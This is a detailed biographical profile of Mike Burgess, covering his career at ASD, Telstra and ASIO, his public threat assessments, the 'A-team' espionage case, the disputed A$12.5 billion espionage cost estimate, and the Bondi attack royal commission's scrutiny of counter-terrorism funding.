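# Mike Burgess: career and public positions of the head of Australia's security service

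## From engineering graduate to head of two intelligence agencies, 1988–2019

Mike Burgess is an Australian electronics engineer and intelligence official who has led the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, since September 2019. ASIO investigates threats such as terrorism, espionage and foreign interference (covert or threatening activity by a foreign power to influence or harm people and institutions in Australia). Burgess came to ASIO from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications, defends Australian networks and conducts authorised offensive cyber operations to disrupt or damage an adversary's computers or communications.

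### From radar to signals intelligence, 1988–2013

Burgess came to Australia from England in 1973, aged seven, and was the first in his family to go to university. He graduated in 1988 from the South Australian Institute of Technology, a predecessor of the University of South Australia, according to the university's profile of him (University of South Australia, 2019). His degree was in electrical engineering according to the profile, but in electronics engineering according to Burgess himself and the biography in the Lowy Institute's *Offensive cyber and the people who do it*. He first worked in signal processing at the defence contractor Thorn EMI, then moved in 1991 to the government's defence research organisation to work on imaging radar, which builds pictures from radio echoes.

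Burgess entered intelligence by answering a newspaper advertisement. He told the historian Andrew Hammond (2022), in the podcast episode *SPY CHIEFS*, that it was about the size of a postage stamp and mentioned little besides the Department of Defence, and that whoever picked up the telephone said only "hello". The employer was the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD), which was renamed ASD in 2013. It worked in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. In a speech to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (2018), Burgess recalled that few Australians had heard of DSD in 1995 and that it had no legislation of its own until the Intelligence Services Act of 2001.

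Burgess stayed for 18 years and moved from technical work into management. Little is public about most of that time. Hammond introduces Burgess as a former senior Australian at Pine Gap, the intelligence facility that Australia and the United States run jointly in central Australia, but gives no dates. Burgess does speak freely about the agency's double role as "poacher" of other countries' communications and "gamekeeper" of Australia's own. The reasoning is that people who know how to get into a network are well placed to say which defences would have kept them out.

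Burgess was deputy director for cyber and information security from 2008 to 2013, according to The Canberra Times, and his work was mostly defensive. He helped set up a national Cyber Security Operations Centre, the forerunner of today's Australian Cyber Security Centre, and urged organisations to adopt basic security measures. The Defence Signals Directorate (DSD) had ranked 35 strategies against network intrusions, and at a security summit in Canberra in July 2011 Burgess argued that the first four would prevent most of them. These were patching applications, patching operating systems, cutting the number of users with administrator rights, and letting only approved programs run (application whitelisting). According to iTnews' *Defence cyber security chief pushes intrusion prevention*, Burgess said that these steps would have stopped over 70 per cent of the intrusions that came to DSD's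 attention in 2009. Together with newer security technology, they could repel up to 85 per cent of attempts.

The four measures act at different points of an attack. According to the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD) paper, malicious code first runs on a workstation, where it can reach any data the user can reach, and then spreads. Patching closes known flaws that let the code run, and DSD wanted the high-risk ones in operating systems closed within two days. Restricting administrator rights slows the spread, because code that runs under an ordinary account has only that account's powers. For the same reason, DSD told the remaining administrators to read email and browse the web from a separate, unprivileged account. Whitelisting blocks every program that is not on an approved list, so unlike antivirus software it does not depend on recognising malicious programs. It is the only one of the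 four with an unqualified "yes" at all three stages of an intrusion in DSD's table, *Top 35 Mitigations*.

The percentages are DSD's own retrospective judgement of the cases reported to it, and nobody can say how the unreported ones would have gone. Australian Government guidance on the top four promised help only against intrusions of low to moderate sophistication, though that still covers a great deal. Burgess made the same point seven years later as head of the agency, which by then had a longer list called the Essential Eight. He said in the 2018 ASPI speech that most of the hacking cases ASD investigated were caused by a known problem with a known fix.

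In the 2011 talk, Burgess also made an argument that he later carried into the private sector. He said that information security specialists tended to prohibit new technology, but people would use it anyway, so the useful advice was how to use it with the least risk. DSD therefore avoided a negative line on cloud computing, and for the first time it invited other agencies to comment on a draft of its information security manual.

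### Telstra, consulting and boards, 2013–2017

In February 2013 Burgess joined Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, as chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's data and networks. Corporate security teams tend to refuse most proposals, and staff then find workarounds that create new risks. Burgess thought security teams should help the business do what it wanted by saying yes, with conditions. iTnews' *Tackling the human problem of security* described the programme he built on that idea, called "discovery and influence". For discovery, analysts searched Telstra's data for attacks that nobody had seen before and for unintentionally harmful behaviour by staff. For influence, a team member talked to the person concerned and worked out a safer way to do the job, as Burgess saw little value in punishment.

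The same team produced the "Five Knows of Cyber Security", which Burgess co-authored. The five things a company should know are the value of its data, who has access to it, where it is, who is protecting it and how well it is protected. Telstra's *The Five Knows of Cyber Security* presented the list as a way to bring senior managers into a discussion that technical staff usually had among themselves. In CIO's *Telstra's 'five knows of cyber security'*, Burgess gave the example of a firm that believes its own IT department is protecting its data when a business deal has given that job to others. In this view, boards did not need specialists because cyber security was a business risk like other complicated risks. Burgess told the same audience that espionage was a small but significant part of the problem. Most of it was ordinary crime, along with disgruntled staff and protesters, and he said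 the private sector had to deal with that itself.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the programme worked. Burgess said it had engaged staff at every level, and a Telstra spokesperson praised it when he left, but both had an interest in its success.

In 2015, while Burgess was its chief information security officer, Telstra bought Pacnet, a telecommunications and data centre operator based in Hong Kong and Singapore. Soon after completing the purchase, Telstra learned that an intruder had got into Pacnet's corporate network. According to SC Media, the intruder got in through an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary input field. The intruder then uploaded malware that captured the credentials of users and administrators, and had access to email and other business systems. Telstra closed the flaw, removed the malware, added monitoring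 and told Pacnet's customers, including the Australian Federal Police. It had no evidence that anyone had taken data from the network, but Burgess said in iTnews' *Telstra reveals large-scale security breach at Pacnet* that the company could not tell from the system logs what the intruder had taken, so theft could not be ruled out. Pacnet's network was not connected to Telstra's own, where the company found no sign of malicious activity.

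Burgess stayed involved in government work throughout. In November 2014 Prime Minister Tony Abbott announced a six-month review of national cyber security strategy. Abbott's *Cyber Security Review* (2014) named Burgess to the review's four-member expert panel, with the head of the Business Council of Australia, a security executive from Cisco and a researcher from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Before the panel's findings came out, Burgess was already telling companies not to wait for them.

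Burgess left Telstra on 4 November 2016. He set up a consultancy to advise boards on security threats and how they could affect a business, as iTnews' *Telstra CISO Mike Burgess quits* reported. According to his Lowy Institute biography, he also sat on the federal government's naval shipbuilding advisory board and the board of the Australian Cyber Security Growth Network, and was a non-executive director of SC8 Limited. Burgess later told Hammond that he had not planned to return to government.

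### Director-General of ASD, 2018–2019

On 1 December 2017, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced that Burgess would return to ASD as Director-General designate. Burgess started work on 4 January 2018 and became ASD's first Director-General when it became a statutory agency on 1 July 2018. In *Maintaining a Strong and Secure Australia* (2017), Turnbull explained that Burgess was chosen for his experience in intelligence and cyber security in both the public and private sectors, which the government expected to be useful as ASD changed status.

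Until then ASD had been a branch of the Department of Defence. As a statutory agency it stayed in the Defence portfolio, but its head now reported directly to the minister. An independent review of the intelligence agencies had recommended the change in 2017, and the bill passed the Senate unopposed, SBS's *Cyber intelligence agency gets new powers* reported. The day after the change took effect, Burgess explained it in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI Artificial Intelligence Master Class* (2018) by saying that ASD needed more freedom in how it recruited, trained and kept specialists. The law also gave ASD two new functions, which Burgess described at the end of July in *Director-General ASD speech to SINET61 2018*. ASD could now advise businesses and the public, as well as governments, on cyber security, and it could act to prevent and disrupt serious cyber-enabled crime offshore. The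 Australian Cyber Security Centre became part of ASD, and because the armed forces depend so heavily on signals intelligence, a lieutenant general, John Frewen, became principal deputy.

ASD's new functions raised the question of whether the foreign intelligence agency would use them on Australians. The News Corp journalist Annika Smethurst had reported on correspondence between senior officials about a plan to expand ASD's remit. Burgess and two department heads disputed the report in a public statement, a step The Conversation described as rare, and the Australian Federal Police later raided Smethurst's home. In the October 2018 speech to ASPI, Burgess again denied that ASD had proposed to spy on Australians and said it had no interest in the communications of ordinary citizens.

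In the same speech, Burgess acknowledged that foreign and domestic communications have become hard to tell apart. A telephone number once carried a country code and a city code, and the telephone was fixed to a wall. An internet message often gives no sign of where it began, and two Australians may write to each other through a server overseas. ASD therefore looks for other markers. For example, it can build an electronic signature of malware it has seen abroad and search for that signature in attacks on Australia. Burgess said such techniques identify foreign threats "unambiguously", even without a location, a strong claim that outsiders cannot check.

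### The 5G advice

In August 2018 the Australian government barred the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE from supplying the country's 5G mobile networks. Burgess disclosed in the ASPI speech two months later what ASD had advised and why, without naming either company.

The argument started from the possible uses of 5G. The network would carry data faster, connect far more devices and respond with much less delay, so power and water supply, health systems and self-driving cars might come to rely on it. An attacker who altered data or shut the network down might then do more harm than one who stole information.

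Operators had traditionally kept sensitive functions in a network's "core" and confined suppliers they distrusted to the "edge", roughly the antennas and base stations. A compromised antenna was a limited problem as long as the core stayed out of reach. Burgess said that the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G, so a threat in any part of the network endangers the rest. ASD spent part of 2018 working with operators and vendors to see whether any safeguard would allow high-risk equipment somewhere in a 5G network. Burgess then advised the government to keep high-risk vendors out altogether. The agency's intelligence and offensive cyber specialists led the analysis, judging how they themselves would exploit the equipment.

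Huawei had been defending itself since before the ban. In June, John Lord, the chairman of Huawei Australia, told journalists in Canberra that there was no proof for any of the many accusations against the company (*National Press Club Of Australia Speech*, 2018, on Huawei's site). In an open letter to members of Parliament, quoted in Lightwave's *Huawei calls Australian security fears 'ill-informed and not based on facts'*, Lord and two fellow directors wrote that Huawei was a private company owned by its employees and that it obeyed national law in each of the 170 countries where it worked. They argued that breaking those laws would end the business overnight. A week after the ASPI speech, a spokesperson responded to a separate report about hacking of a foreign network. The spokesperson pointed to an "unblemished record of cybersecurity" and asked for facts instead of "vague and unverified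 speculation", according to Canal Meio's *Huawei denies foreign network hack reports*.

These replies and the advice largely address different questions. Huawei spoke about its ownership and past conduct, while Burgess spoke about how far damage would spread if a supplier turned hostile, or if its government forced it to. A clean record does not settle that question. The engineering argument explains why a high-risk vendor would be dangerous anywhere in a 5G network, but not which vendors are high-risk. That is a judgement about companies and states, and Burgess offered the public no evidence on it.

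### "Hacking back"

In the ASPI speech, Burgess also warned company directors against "hacking back", or breaking into the systems of whoever had attacked them, which he had heard Australian boards were considering. He said this would be a crime in Australia and that the duty to protect a company's assets does not extend to committing one. He told boards not to spend a dollar on advice about it and to fix their known weaknesses instead. Firms whose defences were already world class could go to the Australian Cyber Security Centre for further help. He added that large organisations could no longer "cry victim" over incidents that anyone could foresee.

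iTnews' *Australia's cyber spy chief slams corporates contemplating "hacking back"* supplied a reason that goes beyond the letter of the law. A company may strike the wrong target, since attackers disguise themselves, and the target may take a private attack for one that the Australian state had approved. Retaliation could then fall on people who had no part in the decision. The article named mining and financial services as the industries where firms were reportedly tempted.

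Critics could object that ASD itself does what it tells companies not to do. Burgess addressed this in a March 2019 speech on offensive cyber operations, *Director-General ASD speech to the Lowy Institute* (2019). Unlike a company, ASD acts under the Intelligence Services Act with a minister's authorisation, and must show that each operation is targeted and proportionate. The answer is legally sound but offers little to a firm that is under attack from abroad and thinks official help will come too late.

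### Appointment to ASIO

On 8 August 2019 the government announced that Burgess would succeed Duncan Lewis, a former special forces commander, as Director-General of Security, the statutory title of the head of ASIO. His term began on 15 September. Burgess told Hammond that the offer surprised him, since he was happy at ASD.

ASD's targets are foreign, whereas ASIO investigates threats to security inside Australia and follows them abroad when they lead there. ASIO is not a police force and cannot charge anyone. Burgess explained to Hammond that, unlike the police, it therefore does not need probable cause to start investigating. It can look into a possible threat until it is satisfied that there is none, and it passes real threats to the police or other partners when they are better able to act.

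Morrison's *Appointment of Director-General of Security* (2019), the official release, cited Burgess's experience in intelligence and cyber security, in both government and business, at a time of "complex emerging threats". At the press conference in Brisbane, the Home Affairs Minister, Peter Dutton, emphasised Burgess's years at Telstra and said he would take ASIO into its next stage of "transformation" (Dutton and Burgess, *Joint Press Conference with Mr Mike Burgess, Brisbane*, 2019). When a reporter asked what that meant, the answer was vague: it was about putting ASIO's best capabilities forward. The Canberra Times took it to mean digital transformation, and InnovationAus read the appointment as a sign of how central technical capability had become to intelligence gathering. Burgess's career supports both readings better than the two men's remarks that day do. The Labor opposition also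 welcomed the choice, and Federal Labor's *Media Appointment Of Mike Burgess* (2019) mentioned his experience in both sectors.

Like Burgess, most heads of ASIO have come from outside the organisation. In *Director-General of Security*, Nigel Brew of the Parliamentary Library found that only one of its 14 heads, Peter Barbour in the early 1970s, had been a career ASIO officer. The first head was a judge, and most of the others came from the military, defence or diplomacy. By contrast, MI5, the British service on which the Australian government modelled ASIO, has drawn 12 of its 17 heads from its own ranks. Australian law gives governments wide discretion in choosing a head. The Governor-General appoints on the Prime Minister's advice, for up to seven years, and the Prime Minister only has to consult the Leader of the Opposition first.

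Like most heads of ASIO, Burgess came from outside the organisation, but he was unusual in being an engineer. In 2022 he called himself "the odd pick" and guessed that only the minister and the Prime Minister had had him on a list. Brew quotes an objection to outside appointments from the 1970s, when the royal commissioner Robert Hope opposed a rule that the head of ASIO must always be a judge. Hope argued that the rule would exclude ASIO's own officers and remove one reason to make a career there. Burgess's advice to ASIO staff who would like the job is that they will probably have to leave for a while first, because governments want a breadth of experience that one agency cannot give.

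## Speaking in public as an intelligence chief

For most of ASIO's history, its heads said almost nothing in public. Ben Chifley, the prime minister who set up the service in 1949, told Parliament that much of its value lay in working quietly. Even when the Soviet intelligence officers Vladimir and Evdokia Petrov defected in 1954, ASIO's head, Charles Spry, made no statement and did not speak to the media, according to The Strategist's *Seventy-five years of history behind ASIO director-general’s threat assessment*.

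Burgess thinks a secret agency can no longer stay silent. Its powers are intrusive, and people who cannot see its work will trust it only if someone explains what it does and which laws bind it. In the October 2018 speech to ASPI, he gave public trust as his reason for speaking, and ASD sent its first tweet the same day. Public warnings also help people recognise threats that ASIO misses. A foreign service can send hundreds of friend requests a day from fake profiles, and ASIO cannot catch them all, so the people who receive them have to spot them. Exposure disrupts the spies too, because they must drop the identities and methods that ASIO has described and tell their superiors how it happened.

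### From declassified operations to an annual speech

The Prime Minister had disclosed in 2016 that ASD had an offensive cyber capability, but the public knew little about how the agency used it. In the March 2019 speech at the Lowy Institute, Burgess described a battle against Islamic State in the Middle East. As coalition forces prepared to attack, ASD operators in Australia, some 11,000 kilometres away, degraded the group's communications within seconds. Its commanders could not reach the internet or each other, and the coalition retook the territory. The cyber operation took weeks to plan. Burgess said that no previous cyber operation had been so closely synchronised with troops on the ground.

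Burgess also described a young ASD officer who posed online as a terrorist commander. She won the trust of a radicalised man who was trying to join a terrorist group overseas and got him to change how he communicated, so that the real terrorists could not contact him. She then persuaded him to move to another country, where partner agencies could deal with him.

Burgess left out the date and place of the battle, the technique that broke the communications, and the names of the man and the countries involved. He said more about the officer, a science graduate from the suburbs who enjoyed yoga and touch football. These details suited the speech, which he openly called a job advertisement. ASD had found it hard to recruit for a job whose title, "covert online operator", was itself secret.

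Burgess continued to speak publicly when he moved to ASIO. In February 2020 he gave the first Annual Threat Assessment, a public speech on threats to Australia, and said he wanted to get beyond "the bureaucratic language of annual reports" (text in The Strategist, *ASIO director-general's annual threat assessment*, 2020). By June 2026 he had given seven of these assessments, along with other lectures. Corera, Bassi and Taylor counted three major speeches in 2025 (*Australian Security Intelligence Organisation on Warning Time in the Current Strategic Era*, 2025).

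Burgess does not describe how cases are declassified, but the finished accounts show what is removed. People get invented names or none, a foreign state becomes "a foreign regime", dates become "several years ago", and there is rarely any hint of how ASIO found out. The accounts keep the behaviour that a potential victim might recognise. In the June 2026 speech, reproduced in *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026), Burgess described a man whom a foreign government had pressed for ten years to return to his birthplace. Officials telephoned him late at night, and one came to Australia posing as a tourist to fetch him. The regime detained his relatives. The account contains almost nothing a journalist could look up, though someone in a similar position would recognise the pattern at once.

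### The "A-team"

The case that caused the most argument came in February 2024, when Burgess used *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* to describe a foreign intelligence unit whose priority target was Australia. ASIO called it the "A-team", for "Australia team". Its members searched professional networking sites for people with access to privileged information. They used names such as Sophy and Ben, claimed to work for invented companies such as Data 31, and offered thousands of dollars for reports on subjects like trade and defence, with more for "inside" information. If a target showed interest, they tried to move the conversation to an encrypted app and might offer a trip overseas. "Sophy" asked one man, whom Burgess called Ian, for information not available online and suggested he not mention who he was working for. ASIO stepped in before Ian gave away any secrets.

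Several years earlier, Burgess said, the team had recruited a former Australian politician who "sold out their country, party and former colleagues". The politician had proposed bringing a prime minister's relative into contact with the spies, but that plan did not go ahead. In another scheme, Australian academics and political figures accepted invitations to an all-expenses-paid overseas conference, where A-team members posing as bureaucrats asked who had access to government documents. A few weeks later, one of the academics began passing on information about defence priorities. An aspiring politician described the factions in his party and named its up-and-coming members.

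ASIO confronted the Australians involved, some of whom had not known who they were dealing with, and then turned to the spies. In late 2023 the team's leader was grooming another Australian online when the supposed target revealed himself as an ASIO officer and told him to stop. Burgess said he published the story because Australians needed to know what such an approach looks like, and because publicity was part of the operation against the team. If the leader had not told his superiors about the conversation, he would now have to explain why.

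Burgess named neither the country nor the politician. He said that friendly nations also spied on Australia and that he wanted people to watch for the behaviour, whatever the nationality, according to The New Daily's *ASIO boss reveals spy ring recruited former politician*. In a statement the next day, he said that ASIO wanted the foreign service to know its cover was blown, but not to "unpick how we discovered its activities", and that the politician was no longer a security concern (InDaily's *Spy chief defends not naming ‘traitor’ ex-politician* (2024)). He had also hinted at a legal obstacle in the speech, saying that several people should be grateful that the 2018 foreign interference laws were not retrospective.

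*ASIO boss ignites political firestorm by refusing to name ex-MP* (Knott, 2024) reports several reactions to Burgess's refusal. Peter Dutton, by then Leader of the Opposition, objected that without a name "there's a cloud hanging over everybody else". Joe Hockey, a former treasurer, called it absurd to make such an allegation without saying more. Two former Labor politicians whose dealings with Chinese donors had once made headlines said they were sure that Burgess had not meant them. Rory Medcalf of the Australian National University defended Burgess, pointing out that an intelligence service can reach a confident judgement from secret sources that would not support a conviction in court. In *Reveal the spy in our midst*, opposition senator James Paterson also opposed naming the former MP, saying it would be unfair and a serious defamation risk.

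These are good reasons for withholding the name, but they do not fully answer Dutton's complaint about telling half the story. The foreign service already knew whom it had recruited, so it would have learned little from the name, but a named person could have sued and demanded to see ASIO's evidence. Burgess could have avoided the problem by leaving the politician out, since the warning about "Sophy" works without that part, but this would have weakened his warning to politicians, who were among the team's targets.

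Ben Scott (2024), a senior adviser at the Australian National University's National Security College, examined what ASIO gave up by going public. An agency that uncovers an enemy operation can reveal it, or keep quiet and exploit it by limiting the damage and feeding back false information. Agencies have historically preferred to keep quiet. In The Interpreter, the Lowy Institute's online magazine, Scott argued that the balance is shifting towards using intelligence, as when the United States and Britain published what they knew of Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He attributed the shift to sharper rivalry between states and to secrets not lasting as long as they once did.

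Scott also inferred that ASIO's private threat to the team leader had failed, or Burgess would not have needed to go public. That is less certain, because Burgess described the confrontation and the speech as parts of one plan. But Scott is right that outsiders cannot tell whether the speech stopped the team. Burgess has since reported espionage at record levels, which does not suggest that the speech deterred it, although there might have been more without the exposure. He was still using the method in June 2026, when he described how ASIO had confronted another foreign service and said he was confirming it publicly in case that service had not told its own government, according to The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2026).

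There is better evidence that the warnings work. In February 2024 Burgess said that 14,000 Australians on one networking site advertised a security clearance or a job in the intelligence community. In July 2025 he said that nearly 2,500 mentioned a clearance and 1,300 claimed to work in national security, and that the numbers had fallen since he first raised the matter. The categories may not match exactly, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

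### The A$12.5 billion estimate

Burgess gave the July 2025 figures in the Hawke Lecture in Adelaide, where he also said espionage had cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year (Dziedzic, 2025, *'Spying at unprecedented levels'*). That estimate comes from the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025), by Anthony Morgan and Alexandra Voce. ASIO commissioned and funded the work, and gave the researchers classified assessments and access to its specialists.

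The total adds the damage from known or suspected espionage to the money that governments, businesses and universities spent preventing and responding to it. Morgan and Voce counted theft by or for foreign states but not spying by one company on another. They published most of the damage item by item. The largest entries are up to A$1.9 billion for trade secrets and other intellectual property stolen from businesses through computer networks, and up to A$1.2 billion for other cyber incidents at medium and large firms.

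The published items total at most A$4.1 billion. The remaining A$8.4 billion or more, about two-thirds of the total, has no public breakdown because the calculations rest on sensitive and classified data. This part covers security spending and cyber incidents at federal agencies. For cyber security, the researchers took each sector's operating expenditure, used industry estimates to work out how much of it goes on information technology and how much of that goes on security, and then estimated how much of the security spending to attribute to espionage. Outsiders cannot repeat this last step, which greatly affects the result because the same defences also keep out ordinary criminals. While at Telstra, Burgess had called espionage a small part of the cyber security problem.

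Morgan and Voce call their figure an underestimate because much espionage goes undetected and nobody can price a lost military advantage. They also modelled harm that counter-espionage may have prevented, such as A$5.9 billion from a week of sabotage to digital industries, but left it out of the total.

The Strategist's *Espionage costs Australia more than $12.5 billion a year* welcomed the estimate as "sophisticated". Pearls and Irritations' *ASIO’s $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn’t add up* objected that ASIO had commissioned the research, supplied the data and then used the result to justify its budget. Greg Austin (2026), of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, found neither a convincing method nor a compelling case study. Austin took the losses from stolen secrets and disloyal insiders to be A$2.8 billion, about 0.1 per cent of national output (the article gives 0.001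 per cent, apparently an arithmetical error). Austin accepts that China is a grave espionage threat, but thinks the worst damage is to political and military secrets, where a dollar figure means little.

In the same lecture, Burgess said that ASIO had disrupted 24 major espionage and foreign interference operations in three years, more than in the previous eight years combined. ASIO had already counted 12 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, according to its annual report, which the Australian Institute of Criminology cites. If ASIO counted the same way both times, between one and 13 of the 24 came after 2023, depending on when the three years began. The figure therefore shows a jump around 2022 but not a continuing rise. It also depends on what ASIO calls "major" and how many officers it had looking for these operations.

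### Critics in Australia and China

Michelle Grattan, a political journalist and professorial fellow at the University of Canberra, profiled Burgess in August 2025, just after he appeared beside Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to announce that Iran was behind antisemitic attacks in Australia. In *Mike Burgess, the spycatcher who gives ASIO a very public face*, she called him "a relentless public promoter of ASIO's role and successes" and said he had a higher profile than any earlier head of the service. She also said he had bipartisan respect and praised the Iran investigation as spycraft at its best.

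Pearls and Irritations' *ASIO's Mike Burgess and a lust for the limelight* (2025) was much harsher, and attacked his handling of evidence. In November 2025 Burgess had said that social cohesion was eroding and trust in institutions declining, a claim that outsiders can check, unlike most of what he says. The article cited the Scanlon Institute, which found social cohesion under pressure but steady, and the Australian Public Service Commission, which found that trust in public services had risen significantly. Public services are only one kind of institution, but Burgess's broad claim still looks overstated. He can also qualify a claim carefully while still hinting that it is true. In the Hawke Lecture he mentioned a foreign military prototype that closely resembled an Australian one. He said he could not "categorically say espionage was involved", but added that spy chiefs do not believe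 in coincidences (SBS's *A 'present, costly danger'*).

In a statement of 5 March 2024, *Penny Wong rattles the China can*, former Labor prime minister Paul Keating called Burgess "the resident conjuror" and accused him of running a "goon show". Burgess had declined to name the country behind the A-team, but within days two newspapers reported that it was China. Keating believed officials had staged this to wreck the government's repair of relations with Beijing, and said Labor should have dismissed Burgess on taking office. Keating offered no evidence that Burgess had arranged the leak, but the leak defeated Burgess's stated reason for not naming the country. Paterson called Keating's statement a "serious attack" (Melzer, 2024, *Shadow home affairs minister James Paterson calls out Paul Keating's claim*). Albanese later reappointed Burgess.

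Others think the speeches help build support for giving ASIO more powers. Head (2025), in *As war tensions rise, Australia’s ASIO spy chief ramps up “espionage” scare* on the World Socialist Web Site, noted that the Hawke Lecture came soon after the government had introduced a bill on ASIO's compulsory questioning powers. People who refuse to answer under these powers face up to five years in prison. The bill would have made the powers permanent and extended them to sabotage, communal violence, border security and attacks on defence systems. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *“Far-Left Activists”, Antisemitism and Expanding Powers All Featured in ASIO’s Threat Assessment* (2026) found three of those four subjects in the June 2026 speech. One would also expect this overlap if the threats were growing as Burgess says. The publicity also did not secure everything in the bill, because the government had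 given up on making the powers permanent by the time of that speech. Burgess often says that ASIO is not all-seeing and does not want to be.

Chinese officials also complain, though Burgess says they never complain to him. The Independent reported that at the Lowy Institute on 4 November 2025, he said "an army of Chinese government officials" protested to almost everyone else in the country whenever he publicly criticised China. He said they misunderstood the system, because ASIO works for the government of the day but makes its security assessments independently, and that complaints would not stop it. Eight days later he told a Melbourne audience that two hacking groups were capable of disrupting Australian communications networks. China Daily reported that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the accusations unfounded and said China had lodged "solemn representations".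 Burgess's answer at the Lowy Institute explains why diplomatic pressure should not silence ASIO, but it does not show whether a particular accusation is true, and neither side has published its evidence.

### Who can check

Some cases do reach a court, where the defence can test the evidence. The first person convicted under the 2018 foreign interference laws, a former Liberal Party candidate, received a prison sentence the day after the A-team speech. In July 2025 three people were before the courts on espionage-related charges. Most cases never reach court, because the spies may be overseas, a prosecution may expose secret sources, and Burgess often prefers to cancel a visa or send an officer to the person's door.

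For the rest, Australians depend on a few people with access. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent statutory officer, can enter ASIO's premises, read its files and compel its staff to answer questions. Parliament's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security reviews ASIO's administration and spending but cannot by law review particular operations. The Inspector-General could therefore compare the A-team story with the file behind it, while most members of Parliament, including those Dutton said were under a cloud, could not. But the Inspector-General's job is to judge whether ASIO acted lawfully and properly, which is different from judging whether its head described a case fairly in a speech.

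## Weighing spies against terrorists, before and after the Bondi attack

Burgess has used his speeches to say which threats worry ASIO most, and the ranking has changed during his time in charge. Espionage and foreign interference ranked first in early 2023, and terrorism ranked equal with them in 2024. On 14 December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and the following month the government set up a royal commission. The commission is examining, among other things, whether ASIO had put enough people and money into counter-terrorism before the attack.

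### How the ranking changed

ASIO sorts what it investigates into "threats to life", chiefly terrorism, and "threats to our way of life", such as espionage, foreign interference and sabotage. The groups overlap, since sabotage of a power or telephone network could also kill people. Terrorism belongs to a wider ASIO category, politically motivated violence, which covers violence in the name of any ideology.

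As head of ASIO, Burgess sets Australia's public terrorism threat level, which he lowered from "probable" to "possible" in November 2022. The Islamic State caliphate had collapsed, and ASIO saw fewer extremists who intended to attack in Australia than in 2014, when it had raised the level. In February 2023 Burgess said that espionage and foreign interference had "supplanted terrorism as our principal security concern" and required more resources, according to the Australian Jewish News article *ASIO identified antisemitism "one of its most pressing priorities"*.

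In 2024 Burgess's agency, ASIO, told a Senate committee that a terrorist attack, or planning for one, remained a "realistic possibility" over the next 12 months. It worried most about an attack by a person or small group using a simple weapon such as a knife, and noted that such an attack had just happened in western Sydney, where a 16-year-old stabbed a bishop. Espionage and foreign interference were still its main concern overall. The government reappointed Burgess for a second term that year, as Intelligence Online's *Mike Burgess, indétrônable gardien du temple d'une sécurité australienne sous tension* (2026) noted.

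In August 2024 Burgess raised the terrorism threat level back to "probable", which means that an attack or attack planning is more likely than not, so the level can be right even in a year without an attack. He said more Australians were radicalising, they were doing so faster, and more of them were willing to use violence. He later told the royal commission that the war in the Middle East was a factor but not the direct reason. In his view, Australians had let antisemitism and other hostile reactions to the war go unchecked, which made violence seem more acceptable.

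Burgess did not mention Jewish Australians when he raised the terrorism threat level, because ASIO had not assessed them as the most likely target. In October 2024 arsonists attacked a Jewish eatery in Bondi, and in December a synagogue in Melbourne. ASIO traced both attacks to Iran. During 2025 Burgess told the Senate that antisemitism was the most pressing threat to life ASIO was dealing with. Twelve days before the Bondi attack, Noyes, standing in for Burgess, told senators that Australia had never faced so many different threats at scale at once (Noyes 2025, *ASIO opening statement*).

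### The attack

About 1,000 people had gathered for "Chanukah by the Sea" in Archer Park, beside the beach. The gunmen killed 15 of them and wounded 40, according to LSJ's *Royal commission hands down interim report on Bondi terror attack*. The Australian Federal Police (AFP, 2026) told the Senate that the alleged attackers were a father and son who appeared to have acted alone and been inspired by Islamic State. Police killed the father, Sajid Akram, during the attack and charged the son, Naveed Akram, with 15 counts of murder. The criminal case limits what Burgess and the commission can say in public.

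Richard Lancaster, the barrister leading the commission's questioning, said there was no evidence that any intelligence or police agency had specific information about an armed attack on the event. "In that sense, it was a surprise attack," he said. The dispute is therefore about whether ASIO should have known more.

### Money and staff

Critics can cite the commission's own findings. In an interim report delivered on 30 April 2026, Commissioner Virginia Bell, a former High Court judge, found that funding for the intelligence agencies as a whole rose by 31 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and ASIO's by 37 per cent. Yet she found that the proportion going to counter-terrorism "significantly declined", as SBS News' *Counterterrorism funds 'significantly declined' ahead of Bondi attack* reported. The exact shares are classified, but in May 2026 the ABC, the public broadcaster, put the share at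 about 70 per cent in the years when Islamic State was strongest and at 30 to 40 per cent before Bondi, the lowest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The federal opposition concluded that "as the threat went up, funding went down" (Liberal Party's *Coalition response to Royal Commission's interim Report on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion*). Bell did not go that far, because a share of a budget can fall while spending rises. ASIO's budget grew from about A$560 million to A$770 million over the period, according to AAP's *Anti-Semitism inquiry gets full counter-terrorism data*. Before inflation, ASIO could have cut the counter-terrorism share by about a quarter, say from 70 to 51 per cent, without spending less on it. A fall from 70 to 40 per cent or below would have meant spending less. But the ABC's higher figure comes from the 2010s, and its numbers cover several agencies, so they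 do not show what happened at ASIO after 2020.

The ABC figures also leave out the inquiry into the Iranian arson attacks, one of ASIO's largest, because ASIO paid for it from the foreign interference and espionage budget. The figures therefore understate ASIO's work against antisemitic violence. The omission matters less to the question about Bondi, since ASIO was not looking for supporters of Islamic State in that inquiry.

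Burgess accepts that the share of resources going to counter-terrorism fell. In May 2026 he told the commission that ASIO did "pivot" towards foreign interference in 2022, but said this coincided with a shrinking terrorism caseload and did not leave counter-terrorism short of resources. Those resources increased when the threat level rose again. His officers were stretched in early 2025, yet he did not ask the government for more money in 2024 or 2025. Budget rules would have required him to offer a saving elsewhere, and security clearances for new recruits take about a year. In hindsight, he still thought ASIO had enough resources.

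Burgess judges ASIO by whether it left any serious matter it knew about unaddressed, and he says it never did. That is a sensible test of how a service handles its caseload, but a weak one here because the men accused of the Bondi attack were not in the caseload. ASIO could pass the test even if it had too few people looking for threats it did not know about.

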